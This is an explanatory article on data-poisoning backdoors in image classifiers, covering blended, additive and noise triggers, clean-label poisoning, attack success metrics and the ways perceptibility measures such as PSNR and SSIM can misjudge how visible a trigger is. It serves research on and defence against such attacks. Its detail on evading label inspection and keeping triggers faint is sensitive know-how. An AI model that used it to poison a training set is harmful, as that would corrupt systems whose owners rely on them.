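# Whole-image backdoor triggers: blended pictures, added signals and faint noise in image classifiers

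## How a backdoor is planted in an image classifier

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an image classifier respond to a particular change in a picture, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the classifier outputs a class that the attacker picked in advance, called the target class. On ordinary pictures, it works as its owner expects. Attackers mostly plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means tampering with a small part of the labelled pictures from which the classifier learns.

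In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made a handwriting classifier misread digits with a few bright pixels in one corner, and made a traffic-sign detector mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign. Later that year, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) replaced the small visible mark with a whole-image trigger, a faint change to the entire picture.

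### Pictures, numbers and labels

A digital picture is a grid of brightness values, each a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). A greyscale digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten numerals, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in this research, has 3,072. A network receives only these numbers. Chen and colleagues made copies of a face photograph in which every value shifted at random by up to five levels. The copies look alike to a person, but the network receives a different list of numbers for each one.

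A classifier is a function that uses many adjustable parameters to turn those numbers into a class. To set the parameters, the trainer runs labelled examples through the network, computes a loss (a measure of how far the output is from the label), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that examples the network gets wrong change the parameters more than examples it already gets right. This helps an attacker, because a few pictures that the network keeps getting wrong can have an influence out of proportion to their number.

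### A changed-label poisoning from start to finish

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker who wants a network trained on them to output "bird" on demand first chooses a pattern. In the version that Turner and colleagues reproduced, the pattern is a black-and-white square of three by three pixels in a corner of the image. She stamps the square on 150 photographs of things other than birds, changes their labels to "bird" and puts them back in the training set. This is called changed-label poisoning (also "dirty-label" or "corrupted-label" poisoning), and it requires no other changes to the training set.

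The victim then plants the backdoor by training the network as usual, with an ordinary loss. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) expresses this loss as the sum of the loss on the untouched images and the loss on the poisoned ones. The same parameters have to reduce both. Suppose a stamped photograph of a truck is labelled "bird". Thousands of other trucks in the set are labelled "truck", so the vehicle's shape can't explain the odd label, but the stamp can, because it appears on all 150 altered pictures and no others. A network that associates the stamp with "bird" can therefore reduce the second part of the loss while barely increasing the first. Later, the attacker can put the same square on any picture and the network will classify it as "bird".

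It takes very few images. Turner and colleagues found the attack very effective with about 75 poisoned images out of the 50,000.

Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored classifier to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only looks for the trigger, with a final stage where the second can override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the architecture, so training has to build the trigger detector into the classifier itself. Gu and colleagues found roughly this when they looked inside their traffic-sign detector. In its last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns), three groups of neurons became active when, and only when, the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the other neurons.

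Ordinary pictures do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored network classifies them about as accurately as an honest one. On digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean images than the honest network, and the trigger failed in at most 0.09 percent of cases. On traffic signs, with three different stickers as triggers, average accuracy on clean images was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent, against 90.0 percent for the honest detector. Even the largest drop, almost three points, would look suspicious only to a user who had a good idea of the honest detector's accuracy.

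### How researchers score an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger, so 150 images out of 50,000 is 0.3 percent. Some papers instead report the class poisoning rate, which is the share within the target class. If the attacker had stamped 150 of the 5,000 real birds, the poisoning rate would still be 0.3 percent, but the class poisoning rate would be 3 percent. Readers comparing figures across papers need to check which rate each paper reports.

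Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. Suppose the test set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 per class. If the backdoored network classifies 9,400 correctly, its clean accuracy is 94 percent. Researchers compare this with the accuracy of the same network trained on untouched data. To measure the attack success rate, they add the trigger to the 9,000 photographs that do not show birds and count how many the network classifies as "bird". If it does so for 8,550, the rate is 95 percent.

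Leaving out the real birds matters because a ten-class network with no backdoor would otherwise score about 10 percent just for recognising them. Turner and colleagues and Guo and colleagues leave them out, but the formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test set.

Chen and colleagues, who worked on face recognition, used a stricter test, counting a success only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85. They also tried wrong patterns, such as glasses different from those in the poisoned images, and none produced the target identity. So their networks had learned to respond to something fairly specific about the trigger, not just to any odd-looking picture.

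### Poisoning with correct labels

Anyone can see that a truck labeled "bird" is a mistake. Turner and colleagues showed that finding such mistakes takes little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images, then used it to rank all 50,000 images in a CIFAR-10 training set, 100 of them poisoned, by how poorly each label matched its image. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

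For a faint trigger this is awkward. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, observe that a trainer who inspects the data can throw out mislabelled images whether or not the pattern on them is visible. The attacker may have hidden the trigger perfectly and still lose the images to someone who merely reads the labels. (At a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent the trainer does have to look in the right place; a random check of 500 images would turn up one or two.)

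Clean-label poisoning avoids the wrong labels that could reveal an attack. The attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels, so an inspector sees birds labeled "bird". When the classifier is in use, the attacker still adds the trigger to a picture of a truck in the hope that it will be classified as "bird".

The drawback is that the network can recognise a bird by its appearance, so training does little to make it learn the trigger, and the attacker needs to alter many more images. Turner and colleagues addressed this by slightly distorting the birds before adding the trigger, which made the birds harder to recognise and the trigger easier to learn. To check that this was the mechanism, they measured the loss on the poisoned images during training, with and without the trigger. The loss was low with the trigger but stayed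 high without it, which means that the network was relying on the trigger to classify those birds correctly.

An attacker can also poison too many images. Barni and colleagues require the trigger to be sufficient for the network to predict the target class, but not necessary. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in a class, the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent, a failure any routine test would expose.

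### What the attacker knows and can do

In the *BadNets* experiments, the attacker trains the network. A customer who outsources training or downloads a finished model receives a network with a backdoor in it. Guo and colleagues call this full control and contrast it with partial control, where someone else trains the network and the attacker can only tamper with the data.

Most research on whole-image triggers assumes that the attacker can add or alter training images but does not know the model. Chen and colleagues assume the weakest attacker, who knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data and adds only a few samples, for instance as a member of the team that collects photographs for a company's door-entry system. In their tests on a dataset of about 600,000 images, five poisoned samples were enough to make the network identify one particular photograph as somebody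 else, and around 50 were enough to plant a pattern that works on any face. Barni and colleagues give the attacker access to a share of the target class's images but do not allow any change to labels. Turner and colleagues let the attacker know the architecture and the training procedure. They also tested an attacker with only approximate knowledge, and the attack was weaker but still worked.

An attacker's kind of access affects whether they can choose the labels. An insider may be able to write them. Guo and colleagues mention another route, in which the attacker leaves doctored pictures on the internet for a trainer to collect. This attacker usually cannot choose the labels, because the trainer adds them afterwards, which leaves only clean-label poisoning.

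### Two occasions for noticing a trigger

A person or a program can notice a trigger either in the training set or when the classifier is in use. The trainer has the labels and can spend as long as necessary examining the images and comparing them with one another. When the classifier is in use, each picture arrives alone and without a label, and very often nobody looks at it before the network classifies it.

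Attackers can make the trigger faint in the training images and strong at test time. Chen and colleagues did this and found that success rose steadily with the strength of the test-time pattern. Turner and colleagues tried it with a corner pattern whose contrast they cut from 255 levels to 16 in the training images. Whenever that faint pattern worked on more than 20 percent of test images, the full-contrast pattern worked on essentially all of them. Papers therefore report both a training strength and a test strength. Anyone who calls a trigger invisible has to specify whether they mean in the training images or the test images, since a high attack success rate may come from a much stronger pattern than the one a trainer could have seen.

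### From the patch to the whole image

A patch overwrites a few pixels completely and looks out of place on a natural photograph. Chen and colleagues blended their pattern into the image instead so that people would find it hard to notice. Patches are also vulnerable to the random cropping and flipping that trainers routinely use to add variety to their images. Turner and colleagues found that this made a one-corner pattern practically useless until they copied it into all four corners. If a pattern fills the frame, cropping removes only its edges.

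A whole-image trigger makes up in area what it gives away in intensity. There is some evidence for this trade in a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, who blended glasses into faces at 20 percent opacity. With 57 poisoned images, large purple sunglasses reached an attack success rate above 90 percent and large but thin black frames only 7.25 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they changed more of the face. (They offer this as a guess, and the two patterns also differ in colour.)

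Whole-image triggers are harder to notice than pasted patches, but they are also harder to use in the physical world. Gu and colleagues put a sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored classifier labeled it a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Nobody can apply a two percent change in brightness to everything a camera records. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that altering the entire image may not be feasible in real attacks, especially once the classifier is in use, so a whole-image trigger suits an attacker who can submit an image file.

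Patch triggers and whole-image triggers both work in the digital setting. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each kind in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. A checkerboard patch gave 94.68 percent clean accuracy and 100 percent attack success, and a cartoon blended over the whole image gave 94.50 and 98.47 percent. But they poisoned 1 percent of the training set for the patch and 5 percent for the cartoon, so these results do not show that the two triggers need the same amount of poisoning.

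The same experiments give a better reason to treat patches and whole-image triggers separately, because a defence that works well on patches may offer little against a whole-image trigger. Gao and colleagues tried adversarial training, which distorts images during training so that the network learns to ignore small changes. Distortions that move pixels around cut the patch's success rate to around 3 percent but did poorly against the blended cartoon. Distortions that change each brightness value by at most four levels cut the cartoon's success rate to 4.56 percent, but they lowered accuracy on clean images by seven percentage points and did poorly against patches.

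Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that bend the image slightly, use a generator to compute a new trigger for each picture, or tamper with the weights of a finished model. Whole-image triggers with a fixed pattern fall into three families. A blended trigger is a second picture mixed into the image at low opacity, such as the Hello Kitty cartoon that Chen and colleagues used. An added signal is a regular pattern of brightness laid over the image, such as the gentle ramp that Barni and colleagues added to handwritten digits or the sinusoidal stripes they added to traffic signs. Faint noise is a fixed, irregular pattern of small changes, which the attacker either draws at random or computes using a stand-in network. The families can overlap, since one of the pictures that Chen and colleagues blended into faces was random noise.

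## What blending and adding do to the pixels, and how the change is measured

At low strength, a blended picture and an added signal can look similar, but they change the pixels differently. Adding a signal makes the same change to every picture and doesn't affect contrast. The change made by blending varies from picture to picture, and it slightly reduces contrast.

### Blending

Chen and colleagues compute a blended image as

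αk + (1 − α)x

Here x is the original image, k is the key picture (for example, the Hello Kitty cartoon) and α is the blend ratio, a number from 0 to 1. The formula applies to each brightness value separately. At α = 0.2, a pixel of 100 under a key pixel of 200 becomes 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120, and a pixel of 230 under a key pixel of 20 becomes 188.

Rearranging the formula gives x + α(k − x), so each pixel moves a fraction α of the way from its own value towards the key's. The first pixel in the example rises by 20, a fifth of the gap of 100, and the second falls by 42, a fifth of the gap of 210. A pixel that already equals the key does not change. No gap can exceed 255, so at α = 0.2 a pixel can move by at most 51 levels, which happens only when it is black and the key pixel is white, or the reverse. The result always lies between the two original values, so it stays within the valid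 range.

The change therefore depends on the image. A grey key brightens a dark photograph and darkens a bright one. Every blended image is the sum of the same faint copy of the key, αk, and a faded copy of the original, (1 − α)x. If α is 0.2, two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 150, and the key is 200 at both, the pixels become 120 and 160, so the difference between them shrinks from 50 levels to 40. Blending multiplies the original's contrast by 1 − α across the whole image.

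At α = 1 the formula returns the key picture itself. When Chen and colleagues gave their poisoned networks the key pictures alone, the networks always put them in the target class. The networks had learned to recognise the pattern even without a face behind it.

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, extend the formula with a mask, which marks the pixels that the trigger must leave alone. Setting α to 1 and masking everything except a small square gives an ordinary pasted patch. Removing the mask and lowering α gives a whole-image blend, so patches and blends are two settings of one formula. (Their paper uses the word "transparency" for α, although the trigger becomes more opaque as α rises.)

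### Adding

Barni and colleagues compute the triggered image as x + v, where x is the original image and v is the same grid of numbers for every image. If v is 20 at two neighbouring pixels with values of 100 and 150, they become 120 and 170 and still differ by 50. The picture keeps its contrast, and subtracting v would restore the original exactly.

Clipping can make a pixel change by less than the added value v. Brightness must stay between 0 and 255, so a pixel of 245 rises by only 10 when v is 20, and a pixel of 5 falls by only 5 when v is −20. Images with large areas of pure black or pure white can lose part of the signal in those areas. On a handwritten digit, a signal that only brightens shows up in the dark background but disappears where the pen stroke is already at full brightness.

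The two main signals that Barni and colleagues add are a ramp and a sinusoid. In an image with m columns, the ramp adds jΔ/m to every pixel in column j, so the added brightness rises evenly from left to right, reaching the amplitude Δ at the right-hand edge. The sinusoid adds Δ sin(2πjf/m), which gives f complete waves of light and dark vertical stripes. In their examples, the ramp (Δ = 40 on 28 columns) changes by only 1.4 levels from one column to the next, while the sinusoid (Δ = 20, with six waves across 32 columns) changes by as much as 22. A noise trigger is also a grid v.

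Truong and colleagues blended a sinusoid into their images instead of adding it. The stripes may look the same, but blending at their ratio of 0.1 also reduces the photograph's contrast by a tenth. Two papers on sinusoidal triggers may therefore alter images differently, and a reader has to find the formula in each to know whether the sinusoid was blended or added.

### Five measures of distortion

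A perceptibility budget is a limit on how much the trigger may change an image. To set one, researchers need a way to measure the change, and five measures are in common use.

The simplest measure is the largest pixel change, which papers call the ℓ∞ norm and usually write as a fraction such as 8/255 or 16/255. Attackers like it because it is easy to enforce. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) computes a noise pattern step by step and, after each step, cuts back any value over the limit. But a 20-level change gives the same result whether it affects one pixel or all of them, and whether it forms stripes, noise or an even brightening that nobody would notice.

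Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Noise that shifts every value of a 32-by-32 colour image up or down by 8 levels gives a distance of 8 × √3,072, or about 443. The same noise on a 224-by-224 image gives about 3,104, although it looks no stronger. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which compares 20 attacks on six datasets using 24 measures, divides all such distances by the size of the image to avoid this.

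Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the measure that backdoor papers quote most often in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a fainter trigger, and PSNR is infinite for identical images. Halving the strength of an added signal raises it by about 6 dB. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that handle both pictures and text, gives the formula as −10 log₁₀(MSE), which is equivalent to the usual one when brightness values run from 0 to 1.

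PSNR does not depend on where in the image the changes are. Shuffling the pixels of a cartoon blended into a plain grey square makes it look like static, but does not alter the PSNR, Euclidean distance or largest pixel change.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, does take arrangement into account. It compares the two images one small window at a time, using three things: the average brightness in the window (μ), the contrast (σ², the variance) and how closely the two patterns of light and dark follow each other (σxy, the covariance). In its usual form the score for a window is

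SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / ((μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and 1 means identical. *3S-Attack* (2025) contains the common argument for SSIM, that it matches human vision better than PSNR because it includes brightness, contrast and structure.

SSIM can fall only slightly when contrast or brightness changes by a fifth. If a blend at α = 0.2 only fades a window towards its own average, the contrast falls by a fifth, but the score is still about 0.976. Brightening a window from an average of 100 to 120 lowers the score by less than two percent. The score can fall much further in dark areas, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two averages and not on the difference between them. With the constants in common use, a window of pure black that a trigger lifts to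 about 20 levels scores below 0.02.

The fifth measure, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), compares two images by running both through a network already trained on photographs. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives the formula, a weighted sum of the squared differences between the network's internal values for the two images, over several layers. Identical images score zero. LPIPS relies on the network having learned which differences between photographs matter. The score depends on the network, which is VGG in that paper's example and AlexNet in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), and the formula doesn't specify the score at which a person would begin to notice a difference.

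### PSNR worked out by hand

The PSNR of an added signal follows from its formula. The figures here are arithmetic and not measurements, and they ignore clipping.

A squared sine wave averages one half, so a sinusoid with Δ = 20 has an MSE of 20²/2 = 200 and a PSNR of about 25.1 dB. Noise that moves every value by exactly 8 levels, up or down, has an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of about 30.1 dB. For a ramp the average of the squares is Δ²/3, so Δ = 40 gives an MSE of 533 and about 20.9 dB. (Summing the 28 columns of a digit one by one gives 20.6.)

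"Noise of 8 levels" can mean that the attacker shifts every value by exactly 8, up or down, or draws each shift uniformly from the range between −8 and 8. Drawing from the range cuts the MSE to a third and raises the PSNR to about 34.8 dB, but the largest pixel change stays the same.

Clipping makes the real change smaller, so measured values should be slightly higher than these. Results from Liu and colleagues provide a check. They measured 30.42 dB for one of their attacks, FGSM, which shifts nearly every value up or down by 8 levels to fool a model that has no backdoor.

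The PSNR of a blended trigger depends on the picture underneath. At α = 0.2, the worst case is 14.0 dB, when every pixel moves by 51 levels. A key of random noise at the same α gives about 24.8 dB on a plain mid-grey image and about 21.8 dB on an image whose values spread evenly from black to white. When a paper reports one PSNR for a blended trigger, that figure is an average over its test images.

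Averaging MSE over many images can rank methods differently from averaging PSNR, even though a lower MSE always means a higher PSNR for any single image. In the measurements of Liu and colleagues, SmoothFool, which makes smooth distortions of varying size, looks more visible than FGSM by average MSE (65.3 against 59.2) but less visible by average PSNR (34.4 dB against 30.4 dB). A few heavily distorted images raise the average MSE a great deal but barely lower the average PSNR. This problem hardly affects a trigger with a fixed added signal, because it changes every image by about the same amount.

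### Triggers that the numbers put in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues printed one face photograph blended with the cartoon and one blended with random noise, both at α = 0.2. The cartoon was clearly visible, like a watermark, while the noise was hard to notice. The upper limit on the pixel change is 51 levels in both cases, and PSNR does not separate them well either. By the arithmetic above, the noise gives a PSNR between 22 and 25 dB on most pictures, and a cartoon with a similar spread of light and dark values would give a similar result. The cartoon is probably easier to see because it has outlines and large connected areas, which people recognise even when they are faint, and noise has neither.

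Truong and colleagues met the same problem when choosing blend ratios. They looked for the highest α at which the alteration was not yet completely apparent, and settled on 0.1 for a sine wave but 0.5 for what they call a low-variance pattern. They made this pattern by taking a picture from outside the dataset and keeping only the parts that correspond to minor kinds of variation among the training images. Its alteration was not completely apparent even though blending at 0.5 halves the contrast of the photograph. So comparing α values doesn't show which trigger is fainter unless the key is the same.

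Barni and colleagues considered the ramp better hidden than the sinusoid, even though the ramp has the worse PSNR. They judged the ramp invisible on dark digits at Δ = 40, where its PSNR is about 20.9 dB. They called the sinusoid on traffic signs "almost" invisible at Δ = 20, where its PSNR is about 25.1 dB.

The formulas partly explain this. The ramp raises the average brightness by 20 levels, and that even lift accounts for three quarters of its MSE. The rest comes from a gradient of 1.4 levels per column, with no edges, whereas neighbouring columns in the sinusoid can differ by 22 levels. PSNR adds up all of these changes regardless of kind. SSIM would also score the ramp poorly, because much of a digit image is black background, where a small lift gives a score near zero.

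Barni and colleagues judged visibility by looking at their own images. A viewer who has never seen the original digit has no reason to expect a perfectly black background, but someone comparing the two digits side by side might well see a grey edge on the right. Chen and colleagues and Truong and colleagues also relied on their own eyes. These judgements are good evidence that the measures can differ from what people see, but weak evidence about where the limit of visibility lies. Liu and colleagues, who also ran surveys, concluded that a significant gap remains between measured image quality and what people notice.

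### The same measures for ten attacks

Most papers on a new attack measure only a few triggers, each with the authors' own settings. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten attacks under one protocol. They used CIFAR-10, the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels) and Imagenette (ten classes, which they reduced to 80 by 80 pixels). They trained three kinds of network, mostly with 5 percent and 0.3 percent of the training set poisoned, and looked for traces of each attack in the image, in the values the network computes from it, and in the network's parameters. For the image, they compared clean pictures with their triggered versions using ten measures, including the five described here. These image measurements hardly depend on the network, because the trigger is the same whichever model receives it.

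Some of their results for CIFAR-10 are below. The largest pixel change is converted here from a fraction of the brightness range to brightness levels, and the Euclidean distance uses brightness values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Trigger | Largest pixel change | Euclidean distance | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 207 | 2.84 | 25.8 | 0.956 |
| Blended picture (Blend) | 49 | 4.92 | 21.0 | 0.784 |
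| Image warping (WaNet) | 44 | 1.42 | 31.5 | 0.978 |
| Weaker blend in training (Adap-Blend), training images | 36 | 2.63 | 26.4 | 0.903 |
| The same attack, test images | 49 | 4.97 | 20.9 | 0.783 |
| Optimised noise (Narcissus), training images | 16 | 3.43 | 24.2 | 0.818 |
| The same attack, test images | 48 | 9.98 | 14.9 | 0.532 |

Blending distorts an image more than warping, which only bends it slightly. The largest pixel change is nearly the same for both, but the blend's PSNR is more than 10 dB lower, which means about eleven times the mean squared error. This is consistent with how the triggers work, since a warp changes brightness mainly where there is an edge to shift, while a blend changes almost every pixel. LPIPS is also higher for the blend, at 0.048 compared with 0.004 for the warp.

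The patch shows that all of these scores except the largest pixel change can understate how visible a trigger is. The patch is easy to see on a photograph, and its largest pixel change, 207 levels, is by far the highest in the table. But it counts as a smaller distortion than the blend by Euclidean distance, PSNR and SSIM, because it leaves nearly all of the image untouched. Tajalli and colleagues also conclude that one distortion measure is not enough to call a trigger faint.

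Image size also affects these measurements, in opposite ways for patches and whole-image triggers. DFBA, one of the ten attacks, uses a patch of fixed size. Its PSNR was 25.3 dB on CIFAR-10 and 33.1 dB on Imagenette, because the same patch covers a smaller share of a larger picture, while its Euclidean distance stayed at about 3. For the blended picture, PSNR barely changed (21.0 and 20.0 dB), but the Euclidean distance nearly tripled, from 4.92 to 13.8. The choice of resolution and measure can therefore make either a patch or a blend look better in a comparison.

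Across all 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the image measures mostly agreed on how to rank the triggers, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 within each dataset (1 would mean identical rankings). The main exception was the measure of the largest pixel change. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because several of the measures are near-duplicates. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that all of them are imperfect stand-ins for human perception, and they did not show the images to viewers. A small change to the image also did not predict a small trace inside the model, since the correlations between the image measures and the other two groups of measures were close to zero or slightly negative.

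### Which images the budget applies to

The two rows for Narcissus in the table describe one trigger at two strengths. Zeng and colleagues limit the noise to 16 levels in the poisoned training images, which they describe as standard in earlier work. At test time they multiply the noise by, for example, three, which allows up to 48 levels, because they expect test images to receive less scrutiny.

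Tripling a signal multiplies its MSE by nine and should lower its PSNR by 9.5 dB. Tajalli and colleagues measured a fall of 9.3 dB, from 24.2 to 14.9, and clipping probably explains the 0.2 dB difference. A PSNR of 24.2 dB is almost exactly what results from moving every value by the full 16 levels, so the optimised noise changes nearly every pixel by almost the maximum allowed.

The 16-level limit therefore applies to the training images but not to the images that set off the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues say that even at test time their trigger has a smaller norm than existing triggers. This is correct for the largest pixel change, where they list a limit of 48 levels for their own trigger and 51 for a blended picture. It is wrong by a wide margin on the other measures in the table. The magnified noise has twice the Euclidean distance of the blend, a PSNR 6 dB lower, and an SSIM of 0.532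 against the blend's 0.784. A limit on the largest change favours a trigger that pushes every pixel to the limit over a blend that rarely reaches it.

The same attack can also differ in strength between datasets, and between training and test. When Tajalli and colleagues ran Narcissus on Tiny-ImageNet, the largest pixel change was about 51 levels in the training images and 150 in the test images, three times the values on CIFAR-10. PSNR was 19.2 dB in training and 10.4 dB at test. They recommend that papers state the trigger's settings, the dataset's resolution and whether the figures refer to training or test images, and, where possible, report at least one pixel measure together with one perceptual measure.

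### Where the thresholds come from

When a limit on the change to an image is set in decibels, 30 dB is a popular cut-off. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, chose it because most of the other supposedly invisible attacks they examined had a PSNR between 26 and 34 dB, and 30 dB is the middle of that range. The threshold is therefore based on earlier attacks, not on an experiment on human vision. A PSNR of 30 dB corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 8 levels.

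Lin and colleagues built the threshold into the process that generates their noise patterns. The process adds a penalty of one unit for every decibel a triggered image falls below the threshold, and none once the image reaches it. They repeated the work with thresholds from 26 to 34 dB and compared the results with Univ, an older attack that blends a visible pattern into the image.

| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
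|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.30 | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, threshold 26 dB | 26.42 | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, threshold 28 dB | 28.70 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, threshold 30 dB | 30.00 | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, threshold 34 dB | 34.10 | 0.906 | 0.191 |

At a threshold of 26 dB, the new trigger scores 7 dB better than the blend on PSNR but worse on both SSIM and LPIPS. The same is true at 28 dB, where Lin and colleagues describe their trigger as "minimally visible". It is ahead on all three measures only from 30 dB upwards. A plausible explanation is that the penalty included only PSNR, so nothing kept the other two scores good. Tajalli and colleagues warn more generally that attackers can game any fixed benchmark by optimising directly against it.

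Lin and colleagues support the word "imperceptible" with printed examples. The pictures in the body of their paper are so small that the scale alone might hide a trigger, so they print larger versions in an appendix. They report that the trigger still does not show, though this is again the attackers' own assessment.

Cut-offs for LPIPS are even looser. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* counts a set of triggers with pixel changes of up to 32 levels as safely imperceptible because every LPIPS value is below 0.29. Lin and colleagues call the blended pattern in Univ visibly intrusive, though its score is only slightly higher, at 0.297. The two figures come from images of different sizes, and this alone can shift the score considerably. For the blended picture, Tajalli and colleagues measured 0.048 on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and 0.203 on the 80-pixel images of Imagenette, although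 the largest pixel change was almost the same and the PSNR differed by only one decibel.

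## How faint a trigger can be and still be learned

The faintest trigger a network can learn depends on the trigger's strength in the training images, its strength at test time, the number of poisoned images and the kind of pattern. An attacker can often make up for a shortage of one with another. In 2017, Chen and colleagues planted a working backdoor with a cartoon that changed no pixel by more than about five levels during training, but they had to make the cartoon several times stronger at test time to activate the backdoor.

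### Two patterns blended into faces

Chen and colleagues used stills from YouTube videos. After excluding people with fewer than 100 images, they had about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, which they split into separate sets for training, making poisoned images and testing. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network, from scratch on pictures of 47 by 55 pixels. In each pass through the data, they sampled 90 images of each person so that people with many pictures did not dominate. After 450 passes, a network trained on clean data recognised 97.83 percent of the test faces.

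To poison the training set, they blended either the Hello Kitty cartoon or the random noise into randomly chosen faces and labelled all of these with the name of one randomly chosen person. They then blended the same key into every face in the clean dataset and counted successes by their 0.85 threshold. These are all of their results, in percent:

| Key | Training α | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Success at test α = 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.5 |
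|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26 | 37.26 | 83.00 | – |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 230 | 97.19 | 48.03 | 91.79 | – |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 97.13 | 92.96 | 99.89 | – |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 1,154 | 95.59 | 94.01 | 99.92 | – |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 115 | 97.73 | 24.20 | 75.44 | – |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 230 | 97.62 | 58.67 | 95.70 | – |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 577 | 97.61 | 83.69 | 99.61 | – |
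| Cartoon | 0.05 | 1,154 | 97.22 | 94.19 | 99.99 | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 97.81 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 230 | 97.59 | 8.69 | 53.77 | 96.74 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 577 | 97.49 | 27.96 | 85.92 | 99.87 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 96.91 | 44.90 | 95.63 | 100 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 230 | 97.90 | 5.06 | 74.70 | 99.92 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 97.73 | 6.80 | 75.02 | 99.97 |
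| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

At α = 0.02 the cartoon is very faint. Cutting its strength tenfold adds 20 dB to the PSNR, so these training images would be at roughly 42 to 45 dB, compared with the 22 to 25 dB calculated for α = 0.2. With 115 of them, the cartoon reached 83.00 percent when tested at α = 0.2, and with 577 it reached 99.89 percent. But the cartoon is plainly visible at 0.2, and Chen and colleagues never tested it at the strength used in training. The table therefore shows that a network can learn from a cartoon at α = 0.02, but not that it would respond to one that faint.

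The noise had to be stronger than the cartoon. Its best result with 115 images, 97.43 percent, came from training at α = 0.2 and testing at α = 0.5, which halves the photograph's contrast. Noise is harder to see than a cartoon at the same α, but the higher α offset some of that advantage here.

The number of poisoned images is tiny compared with 600,000 but large compared with the number of pictures of one person, which averages fewer than 470. If the 90 draws per pass came evenly from everything under the target's name, 115 poisoned images would take up about 18 of them, and 1,154 would take up about 64. On a dataset without this balancing, the same number of poisoned images would make up a much smaller part of what the network sees.

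### When a stronger training trigger works less well

For a given key and training strength, success in the table always rises with the number of poisoned images and with the test strength. Chen and colleagues point out both patterns. The effect of training strength depended on the test strength. With 1,154 images and a test strength of 0.1, noise succeeded on 44.90 percent of faces after training at 0.1, but on only 14.17 percent after training at 0.2. The stronger training trigger also did worse at this test strength with 115, 230 and 577 images. At a test strength of 0.5, it did better except where both reached 100 percent.

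With the cartoon, the fainter training trigger did better in four of eight comparisons. Some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each result appears to come from a single trained network.

One interpretation is that training makes the network only as sensitive to the pattern as fitting the poisoned images requires. To fit a poisoned image, the network's response to the pattern has to outweigh its response to the face, so a faint pattern requires a larger response per unit of strength than a strong one. Once the loss on the poisoned images is close to zero, training does little to increase that response. The network trained on the fainter pattern therefore reacts to it at a lower strength at test time.

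High sensitivity to the pattern should lower clean accuracy, because some clean faces will happen to resemble the pattern slightly. The table is consistent with this. For the same key and number of images, clean accuracy was lower after training with the fainter trigger in all eight comparisons, though in one by only 0.01 points. The largest drop, from 97.83 to 95.59 percent, came from 1,154 faces with the cartoon at 0.02.

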